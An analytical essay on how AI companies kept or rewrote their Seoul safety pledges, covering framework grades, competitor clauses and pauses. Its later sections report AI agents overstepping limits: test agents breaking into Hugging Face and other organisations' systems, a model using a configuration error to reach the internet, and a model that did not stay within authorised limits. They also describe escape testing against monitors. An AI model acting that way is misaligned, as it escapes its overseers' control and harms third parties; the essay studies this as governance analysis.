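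### Who published a safety framework

The Seoul signatories' safety frameworks were due by 10 February 2025, when the Paris summit opened. Only four companies had a framework by September 2024, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). By December 2025, METR counted twelve of the twenty signatories with frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

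The other eight were 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Two of them had published related documents. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Mistral and Zhipu still had no framework when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence in June 2026.

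Inflection and Samsung could say they had no frontier models for the pledge to cover. This excuse is weaker for Mistral and Zhipu, which compete with the leading developers.

Eight of the twenty companies still had no framework ten months after the deadline, even though a company that signed for its reputation should have taken care to meet such a visible one. Perhaps they had already got the publicity they wanted from the signing ceremony, or judged that few people would notice a missing document.

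The Midas Project checked the sixteen original signatories just after the deadline. It reported in a press release in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. The Midas Project graded content as well as timeliness, so a company could publish a framework and still fall short, as Meta did.

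xAI had only a draft by the deadline. It gave itself three more months to finish the framework, missed that date too, and published the final version in August 2025. In July, between the draft and the final version, it released its Grok 4 model. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, report that Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded thresholds in the draft, and that the final version no longer contained those thresholds. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally describe a model and its safety tests, despite having promised to share its evaluation results.

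Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in late March 2025 but didn't publish a model card until about three weeks later, and it published a fuller account after that. In August, 60 members of the UK Parliament signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promises. Google replied that it was keeping them.

The Seoul text only partly supports the lawmakers. It lists public reporting as a current best practice, and in it companies promise to be transparent about how they carry out the commitments, but it sets no date for publishing documents on a particular model. Google had also called the March version experimental, so it could argue that the full release came later. The lawmakers could embarrass the company but had no body to take the complaint to. A company that signed for its reputation has some reason to avoid such letters,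 but not much if the pledge's wording lets it deny the charge.

### What the frameworks contain

A company can meet the deadline with a weak framework. Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave firm promises more credit than statements that a company "may consider" something.

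Anthropic scored 34 per cent, OpenAI 33 and G42 24. The median was 18 per cent, and Cohere came last with 8. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median, so most companies could have promised much more without inventing anything. Stelling and colleagues accept that the scores are low partly because the standard was too high for a young industry.

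Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the field has no clear methods for defining acceptable risk or for linking it to what a model can do. This makes vague thresholds easier to excuse. Companies may also have preferred vague thresholds because outsiders would struggle to show that a model had crossed one.

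A lack of technical methods cannot explain the weak governance provisions, because banks and airlines have long had internal auditors and senior risk executives. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero. Anthropic scored 75 per cent on the latter, so an AI company can evidently create such a post. A company that signed to reassure worried staff, or whose leaders wanted to bind their successors, should have been precise about who was responsible for what. Most of the frameworks give little sign of either aim.

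In METR's comparison of the same twelve frameworks, nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. Only six, those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, set both. So by December 2025, fewer than a third of the twenty signatories had written both halves of the pause pledge into a framework, and some of those six have since weakened theirs. All twelve frameworks, by contrast, explain how the company may update them.

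Counting such provisions is a generous test, because METR recorded whether a framework contained a condition for halting, not whether it was strict. A company could pass by setting a threshold so high that its models would never reach it. Stelling and colleagues' method has the same weakness, since a company can score well for describing a process that works badly.

### Scores for conduct, and who gives them

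The Future of Life Institute's index covers what companies do as well as what they write. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine developers in six areas, using public evidence and questionnaire answers from five of the companies. The table compares these results with those of the two earlier studies. The index scores are out of 4.3, and a dash means the study did not assess the company.

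| Company | Wang and colleagues, White House commitments | Stelling and colleagues, framework text | Future of Life Institute, safety practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | 83% | 33% | 2.28 |
| **Anthropic** | 80% | 34% | 2.66 |
| **Google** | 77% | 20% | 2.01 |
| **Microsoft** | 73% | 18% | – |
| **Amazon** | 67% | 18% | – |
| **Meta** | 67% | 21% | 1.32 |
| **IBM** | 53% | No framework | – |
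| **Nvidia** | 50% | 16% | – |
| **Cohere** | 43% | 8% | – |
| **Inflection** | 37% | No framework | – |
| **xAI** | – | 16% | 0.65 |
| **Zhipu** | – | No framework | 0.88 |
| **Mistral** | – | No framework | 0.33 |

Anthropic received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Mistral and xAI each an F. The report gives OpenAI a C in its table and a C+ in its text, but the difference is small because OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the usual value of a C+.

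These graders are not neutral. The Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute both campaign for stricter safety practices. One of the seven experts, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, which sponsored California's SB 53. The index also tracks whether companies endorsed an October 2025 letter that the institute organised against building superintelligence. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which then came third in SaferAI's study, though Stelling and colleagues disclose this.

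This kind of bias probably affects the harshness of the grades more than the order of the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic rank in the top two in all three columns, even though the studies used different criteria and evidence. Nvidia and Cohere are the bottom two of the eight companies scored in both of the first two columns. The middle of the list is less stable. Meta scores slightly above Google DeepMind for the text of its framework but well below it for overall practice, partly because Google's framework gives the company more discretion.

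The index found gaps in testing even at the leading companies. None had run controlled experiments on how much its current flagship model could help people cause harm, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished only after the model had been widely used inside the company. Signatories promised in Seoul to assess models before deployment, but the text leaves unclear whether use by thousands of employees counts as deployment.

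The seven companies in the index that signed in Seoul average 1.45, and the two that did not, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, average 0.67. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before they signed. Without those three, the signatories' average falls to about 0.8. Alibaba, at 0.87, scores higher than both xAI and Mistral, which signed. Some experts also gave companies without a framework a little credit just for having signed a pledge. With so few companies, the index provides almost no evidence that signing made a company safer.

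### Which promises companies kept

One comparison among Wang and colleagues' indicators is particularly useful for judging motives. All sixteen companies published information about what their models can do, but only five published the results of safety evaluations, although outsiders can check both equally easily. A company gains customers by describing its model's abilities, whereas safety tests take time and may reveal faults. Wang and colleagues note that market forces clearly encourage companies to report capabilities.

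The theory of reputational signalling predicts that companies will keep the promises outsiders can check and neglect the rest. These results suggest that being easy to check was not enough, and that companies kept a promise when customers would reward them for it. Some of the eleven companies without safety results might reply that the pledge did not cover their models. The July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. The September version applied to any model more powerful than the company's own previous best, so this excuse was weaker for companies that joined later.

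The low score for protecting model weights fits the same pattern, because the work is expensive and customers rarely see it. Secrecy could also explain the score, since describing defences in detail would help thieves. Some signatories also train few models of their own or release their weights openly, so they have less to protect. A low score here is therefore weaker evidence of neglect than a missing safety report. But eleven of the twelve safety frameworks include measures to protect weights, according to METR, so nearly all of these companies publicly promised protection. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft each earned two of the three points, which suggests that a company can reveal something about its security without giving away too much.

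There was no public evidence that eight of the sixteen companies had a programme to reward outsiders for finding faults in their AI systems. Secrecy does not excuse the low score on this measure, because such programmes work only if outsiders know about them. They also cost little compared with delaying a release. Companies may have neglected them because someone has to investigate the steady stream of reports, or because few customers ask about them.

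OpenAI and Anthropic took some steps that offered little commercial reward. They were the only companies to earn the point for sharing non-public information with the government, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. They were also the only two whose red-teaming covered all the risks named in the pledge, from biological weapons to discrimination. Sincerely worried companies would do these things, but a company hoping to hold off a law would also want a good relationship with the government's testers. OpenAI later cited its federal testing agreement when it asked California for an exemption from state rules.

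Companies' descriptions of their own adherence need checking. Salesforce cited its reward programme for reporting faults without saying that it covered AI. Meta counted published documents as sharing information with other companies and governments, although anyone could read them. Wang and colleagues gave neither company the point it claimed. They praised Anthropic for a web page that lists each of its commitments next to what it has done, which makes its claims easier to check.

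None of these scores measures how much the pledge changed a company's behaviour. Suppose one company would have scored 75 per cent without signing but scored 80 after it signed, while another would have scored 10 but scored 40. The first company has the higher score, but the pledge raised the second company's score by six times as many points. To measure the change, researchers would need to know what each company was doing before it signed, and most companies published little about that. The high scores of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could therefore mean that the pledge worked, or that they signed because they were already doing most of what it required.

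### When the law requires the same thing

Scores are harder to interpret once a law requires what the companies had pledged. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* notes that the EU AI Act's duties for the most capable models began in August 2025 and that California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026.

This affects the later evidence most. Wang and colleagues stopped collecting documents at the end of 2024, and the Midas Project graded companies in February 2025, so both measured conduct before these duties began. METR made its count of twelve frameworks after the European rules took effect. xAI, which had already missed the Seoul deadline and its own, dated its final framework 20 August 2025, less than three weeks after those rules took effect. The law is a more likely reason for that timing than the pledge. Both laws applied by the time the Future of Life Institute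 collected its evidence, and the institute linked the fuller frameworks that several companies had published to American and European compliance deadlines.

Even the earlier scores reflect some legal influence, because the EU had already adopted the AI Act and companies selling in Europe knew that binding rules were coming. A company that wrote its framework in early 2025 might have wanted to keep its promise, prepare for the law, or influence the officials still drafting the EU's Code of Practice.

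The law may also make frameworks vaguer, because California can fine a company for breaking its own framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company that promises a specific test by a specific date now takes more legal risk than a rival that makes vaguer promises. If scores for precision fall after 2026, lawyers' caution could be the reason, even if a company's leaders care about safety as much as before.

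Comparing Anthropic's documents could help separate voluntary promises from legal duties. In December 2025, the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its older voluntary policy, which Stelling and colleagues scored because they considered it more comprehensive. If a company keeps two such documents, the law probably does not require the promises that appear only in the voluntary one. Researchers could then watch whether the company keeps those promises when they become expensive.

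Most companies do not clearly separate legal requirements from voluntary pledges, but the laws leave some of the Seoul Commitments voluntary. In California, these include the pause pledge, unless a company has written it into its own framework. The pause pledge is the most useful of these for judging motives, because keeping it could cost a company far more than writing a report.

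## How pledges were rewritten, and when companies held back

Before signing in Seoul, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each promised in their own safety frameworks to hold back models they could not make safe. All three have since made that promise depend more on what their competitors do. Yet in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted training, and OpenAI held back a model it had planned to release. A company's written promises and its actions can therefore suggest different motives, and it matters when each occurred.

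### OpenAI adds a competitor clause

The December 2023 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allowed the company to release models with a risk score of "medium" or below and to keep developing those scored "high" or below. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published eleven months after Seoul, replaced these scores with two levels of capability. A model at the High level could, for example, help a person with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. A model at the Critical level could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without human help. OpenAI will release a High model only once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model also requires such safeguards during development, and OpenAI promises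 to "halt further development" until it has specified them.

The release rules changed less than the new labels suggest. Under both versions, OpenAI could release a dangerous model if safeguards reduced the risk enough, and OpenAI decided whether they did. It also controls how long a halt lasts, because it writes the standard for ending one.

OpenAI also narrowed the framework's scope. It stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk, saying that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that its other policies already banned political manipulation. Fortune (2025) described this as a move from mandatory testing for disinformation to a voluntary consideration. The change does not conflict with the Seoul text, in which companies promised to address severe risks without agreeing on a list of them.

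The competitor clause is harder to reconcile with the Seoul commitments. OpenAI may now lower the safeguards it requires if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that its own change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to prove it. OpenAI reasons that a careless rival could raise the overall risk so much that its own safeguards would achieve less. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, was among the clause's critics.

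Under a less noticed provision, OpenAI's internal safety group considers the "baseline risk" from models that other companies have already released when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. A rival's carelessness can therefore influence any release decision. OpenAI does not have to announce when this happens, so outsiders might not find out.

Suppose OpenAI had set its limit at a 1 per cent annual chance of catastrophe, and a rival then released a model that created a 3 per cent chance. An equally capable OpenAI model with weakened safeguards might create a 2 per cent chance by itself, but add only 0.1 percentage points to the total because most attackers would already be using the rival's model. The competitor clause could allow OpenAI to release it, but the Seoul pause pledge, read plainly, would not, because the companies promised to keep the risks of their own models below their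 thresholds.

OpenAI could argue that the Seoul text, in AGORA's copy, lets companies define thresholds using "other relevant risk factors", which might include what rivals have released. That reading seems strained because the thresholds are supposed to be "pre-defined". But OpenAI's framework still meets the pause pledge as long as the company does not use the clause.

### Google DeepMind's conditions and Meta's threshold

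Google DeepMind had added a similar condition two months earlier. In the version of its framework dated 4 February 2025, six days before the Paris summit, it wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols could depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It also changed what it said about pausing. In May 2024, it had said that if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready, it would put deployment or development on hold, or take other steps to keep the model from becoming dangerous without them. In the February version, it said only that its response might include putting a model on hold.

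Its reason was that some safeguards do little for society unless every developer with equally capable models applies them. This is plausible for the security of model weights, because a thief who cannot steal one company's model may be able to steal another's. But under the new wording the company only says it might pause, which falls short of the Seoul pledge, although METR still counted the wording as a condition for halting.

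A company that loosened one part of its framework could still tighten another. Google DeepMind, for example, extended its framework in September 2025 to cover harmful manipulation and models that might resist human control. Harmful manipulation is close to a risk that OpenAI had dropped from its own framework five months earlier.

Meta's first framework also dates from February 2025, so it had no earlier one to weaken. In it, Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe if it could not reduce the risk. This appears to meet the Seoul pledge, but the word "uniquely" could have the same effect as a competitor clause. If a rival's model already made the same attack possible, Meta could argue that its own model did not uniquely enable it, without having to revise the framework or announce anything.

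### Anthropic drops its unconditional pause

GovAI, an AI governance research centre, explains in its analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's original policy required a set of safeguards for each level of dangerous capability. The company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outstripped its safety procedures, according to the original wording quoted by PC Gamer.

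The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy already contained an exception. In a footnote, the company said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection. If it did, it would also acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, went much further. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, and it put its commitments about competitors in a separate appendix. In place of the old rule, it promised a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, some of which outsiders would review. It also recommended safety measures for the whole industry.

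Anthropic (2026) explained that it had learned a great deal about the old policy's benefits and shortcomings. According to Firstpost, the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor reported that one executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

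The board member was alluding to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him up so that he could not give in to the Sirens. Leaders who are sincerely worried and expect commercial pressure should want pledges that bind them in the same way. By 2026, at least some of Anthropic's leaders seem to have worried more about being unable to respond to rivals than about giving in to that pressure.

Critics objected that the old policy had read as an unconditional promise. If Anthropic had meant to pause only if others did, it could have written that from the start, and people who trusted it because of the promise could have judged the company accordingly. Anthropic's defenders can point out that it had always reserved the right to revise the policy. But a promise to pause is useful only if it holds when competitors are close behind, and Anthropic withdrew the promise for that situation.

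Anthropic strengthened the new policy in other ways over the following months. Its record of changes shows that in April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists version 3.4 in its changelog by 8 July. Outsiders now had more information about the company's risks, but they no longer had its assurance that it would stop.

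Anthropic's new policy does not meet the Seoul pause pledge, which applies whether or not a company is ahead. But Anthropic published its reasons, as the preamble requires when signatories change their approach, so it can still claim to have followed the text.

### What was happening when each company changed its text

The timing of the three revisions matters because pre-emption is the only explanation that directly predicts companies will weaken their pledges when the threat of regulation falls. The table gives the circumstances of each revision.

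| Revision | Threat of binding rules | Capability of models | Conduct of rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Google DeepMind, February 2025** | Falling in Washington, where President Trump had just revoked his predecessor's order on AI. The EU's Code was still a draft. | No public sign that a Google model had reached a threshold | DeepSeek had just released a strong model cheaply. |
| **OpenAI, April 2025** | Low in Washington, but state legislatures were considering hundreds of bills. | OpenAI expected models that could create severe risks "soon". | Google DeepMind's conditions were two months old, and several signatories had missed the Seoul deadline. |
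| **Anthropic, February 2026** | Laws were in force in California and the EU, and New York had passed one. Washington opposed strict rules. | OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity that month. | Google DeepMind and OpenAI both had competitor clauses. |

The first two revisions came soon after the federal government turned against regulation, as would be expected if companies had signed to pre-empt it. But OpenAI also had a reason to revise its framework that was unrelated to federal policy. It wrote that even its most advanced models were not yet dangerous enough to need the strictest safeguards, but that their successors soon would be. The framework was about to become more burdensome, and a company that had signed because the pledge required little would have reconsidered it at the same point.

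OpenAI was also asking Washington for relief from state laws that spring. If it wanted its voluntary measures to persuade lawmakers, weakening them then was risky, though it may have expected lawmakers to overlook the details. The dates alone don't show which consideration mattered more.

Anthropic rewrote its pledge after binding rules had increased. This timing is only weak evidence against pre-emption, because a company that signed a pledge to prevent a law might also drop it once the law had passed. Anthropic's $20 million donation to Public First Action, in the same month as the rewrite, is stronger evidence. It also makes the company's complaint about the lack of effective regulation more believable than the same complaint from a company that opposed every bill.

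### A competitor clause as a condition or an excuse

A competitor clause suits a company that signed to establish an industry baseline, but it also suits one that found its safeguards too expensive and wants to be able to blame someone else. The details of each clause give some indication of which kind of company wrote it.

To use its clause, OpenAI would have to accuse a rival in public, show that the accusation was true, and prove that its own safeguards were still better. These conditions would be inconvenient for a company looking for an excuse, so they suggest some real interest in avoiding what OpenAI calls "a race to the bottom on safety". But OpenAI's safeguards only have to be better than those of the developer whose carelessness triggered the clause. If that developer had almost none, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still be more protective.

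OpenAI's clause also allows it to do less if rivals are careless, without committing it to do more if they are careful. Under Google DeepMind's version, the company could in principle adopt stronger safeguards once others did, but the version does not specify a rival, test or level of adoption that would be enough. Anthropic came closest to proposing a baseline when it listed the measures it thought the whole industry should take. However, its own exception depends on whether it has a significant lead. In a close race, no company may have one, so every leading developer could have a conditional pause pledge that never applied.

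Similar wording in three frameworks does not mean that all three companies had the same motive, because companies that read each other's documents closely may copy a convenient clause as easily as a good test. OpenAI acknowledges in its framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework influenced how OpenAI chose which risks to track.

The best evidence would be a company invoking its clause. OpenAI could have done so in August 2026, when its own rules began to delay its most advanced model. It added safeguards instead, and neither its August post on the delay nor its September account of the release mentions the clause or a competitor's lower standards. This suggests that OpenAI had not written the clause simply to escape the first burdensome obligation, although it may also have held back because it saw no rival whose conduct met the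 conditions.

### OpenAI's first pauses

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July.

OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. OpenAI said the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays", and estimated that monitoring a model used about a fifth as much computing power as running it.

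These pauses are weak evidence of sincere concern because they followed a public scandal. OpenAI needed to reassure customers and officials, and it could expect investigators to ask what it had done. It also had a practical reason to stop, because training agents in an environment they could escape from risked another break-in. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports the company's position that the measures were not simply a reaction to the breach but part of a wider tightening of standards, which could also be true alongside these other motives.

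The delay to Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model, is more revealing. On 6 August, OpenAI concluded from internal tests that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. Outsiders had no access to the test results, so OpenAI could have interpreted them more favourably and avoided the delay. A company concerned only with its reputation would have been tempted to do so, although it would have faced a worse scandal if Astra had later caused serious damage.

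Other motives are plausible. California had required developers to follow their published frameworks since January 2026, so ignoring the Critical threshold could have been illegal. The announcement may also have made the model sound impressively powerful. The company was already under scrutiny comparable to an investigation, and many more people than usual were looking for signs of concealment.

OpenAI kept working on Astra through smaller training runs under stricter controls, but many other tasks had to wait until they met the new security requirements. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was Critical but judged the model's safeguards good enough for release (*Path to Astra*, 2026). In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor. In another, which tempted models to attack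 the surrounding security systems, the predecessor tried to do so in 56 per cent of runs and Astra never did. OpenAI restricted the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), four weeks after the first warning. This was the most serious test so far of a pause pledge from the Seoul period. The threshold delayed the model and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, so the pledge had some practical effect. But OpenAI wrote the missing standard itself, tested the model against it and declared that the model had passed, and the Seoul text requires nothing more.

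In April 2025 OpenAI had also said it expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. When Astra reached that level, OpenAI had not yet made the update, so it applied the 2025 wording of the threshold. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for the framework in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the report is right, OpenAI weakened its internal arrangements just before it had to apply the framework to a model at the Critical level.

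### The September pause and the shelved model

OpenAI began its next pause before the public knew of any reason for one. On 20 September, a research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and disclosed the incident and the pause by 25 September. It resumed on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

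For a few days, then, OpenAI accepted the disadvantages of a pause without getting any public credit for it. Concern for its reputation explains this less easily than it explains the July measures, but it remains a possible explanation. After the summer's events, OpenAI had reason to expect that another incident would become public, and California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Managers who expected to explain themselves within a week or two would want to be able to say that they had stopped at once.

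OpenAI seems to have used the pause to improve its security. It had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems, and it fixed the previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the live internet. It did not find a route that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. But OpenAI decided for itself when to resume training, and the public learned of the decision three weeks later, on 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems during a separate review, and that they had not verified OpenAI's claim to have fixed the ones affecting its production safeguards.

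The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra also became public without an announcement from OpenAI. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had abandoned a planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed in November that the company had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

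If OpenAI had shelved the model to improve its image, it would probably have announced the decision itself. Holding back a model that was nearly ready for sale also costs more than pausing an experiment. But an agent that exceeds its instructions is a defective product as well as a dangerous one. A business customer would not want it to delete the wrong files, and OpenAI had strong reason to avoid another break-in. The decision is therefore good evidence that the company's tests can stop a release, but weaker evidence that OpenAI would hold back a model that its customers liked and that was dangerous only to other people.

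OpenAI's written standards became stricter in the same period. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement-learning run. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and again before release. It had also decided to train its most advanced models without live internet access. The 2025 revision therefore did not begin a steady decline in OpenAI's standards, though a study that stopped in early 2026 would have missed the reversal.

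### Anthropic holds back without a pledge

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own records and announced on 30 July that its models had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests. In a post on 31 August, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. As with OpenAI's first pauses, the company faced both a scandal and a practical fault it had to repair, so these measures are weak evidence of its motives.

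InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic later delayed the pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks and said it had decided this independently of any safety incident. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, so delaying it postpones every later stage. If Anthropic's account is accurate, this decision could be more informative than earlier ones, because Anthropic held back without a scandal forcing it to, and after it had removed the unconditional pause pledge from its policy.

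The only evidence for this is the company's word. Developers also postpone training for ordinary reasons, such as late chips or an unfinished design. Anthropic had also called publicly for a slower pace by then, so rushing ahead would have looked hypocritical. Still, the delay is a reason not to treat weaker wording as proof of weaker intentions. In February Anthropic gave up a promise to stop under fixed conditions, and later that year it chose to wait when its policy probably did not require it to.

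### Offers to slow down together

On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate the pace of development, and that governments cooperate across borders. The first step was the only one Anthropic committed to taking regardless of what others did.

The distinction fits what the company had said in February. A company can admit evaluators on its own because doing so takes some time and gives up some secrecy but does not let a rival overtake it. If it slowed down alone, it could lose the market. A company that wanted an industry baseline would divide its promises this way. So would one whose leaders were sincerely worried but thought a less careful rival would take its place. A company that wanted only credit for good intentions could also offer to slow down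 on a condition it never expected rivals to meet.

Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the outside groups Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

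thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise, because Anthropic had offered evaluators the same access as employees and Altman had said OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI described the evaluators as receiving "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use. It presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. In two months, a promise made in response to a competitor had become a narrower one made to the government.

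The agreements also came at a convenient time for OpenAI. California had just sued the company over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Outside evaluators could help the company's defence and its reputation. But even with restricted access, they could also produce damaging findings, which makes the agreements riskier for OpenAI than another statement of principle.

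Altman and fellow OpenAI leader Greg Brockman later proposed limits on how far AI systems should surpass human abilities, which the industry could raise as safety techniques improved. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Common standards would keep careful companies from falling behind, as People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* explains. Altman and Brockman cited the September pause as a costly decision that OpenAI had made without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards.

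This proposal repeats the industry-baseline argument, but OpenAI had now given something up itself, which gave it more standing to make the argument. The proposal appeared a few hours after Amodei had presented ideas for legislation on the pace of development. Amodei was asking for a law, whereas OpenAI left open who would enforce its limits and what part governments might play. The difference matters because a developer that wants to bind its rivals should care a great deal about enforcement.

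The companies would also need a way to check on each other. OpenAI suggested setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its models' scores over time to help establish a common measure. But it calculated them with internal code, so a rival deciding whether to slow down would have to trust OpenAI's figures on how far its models had advanced.
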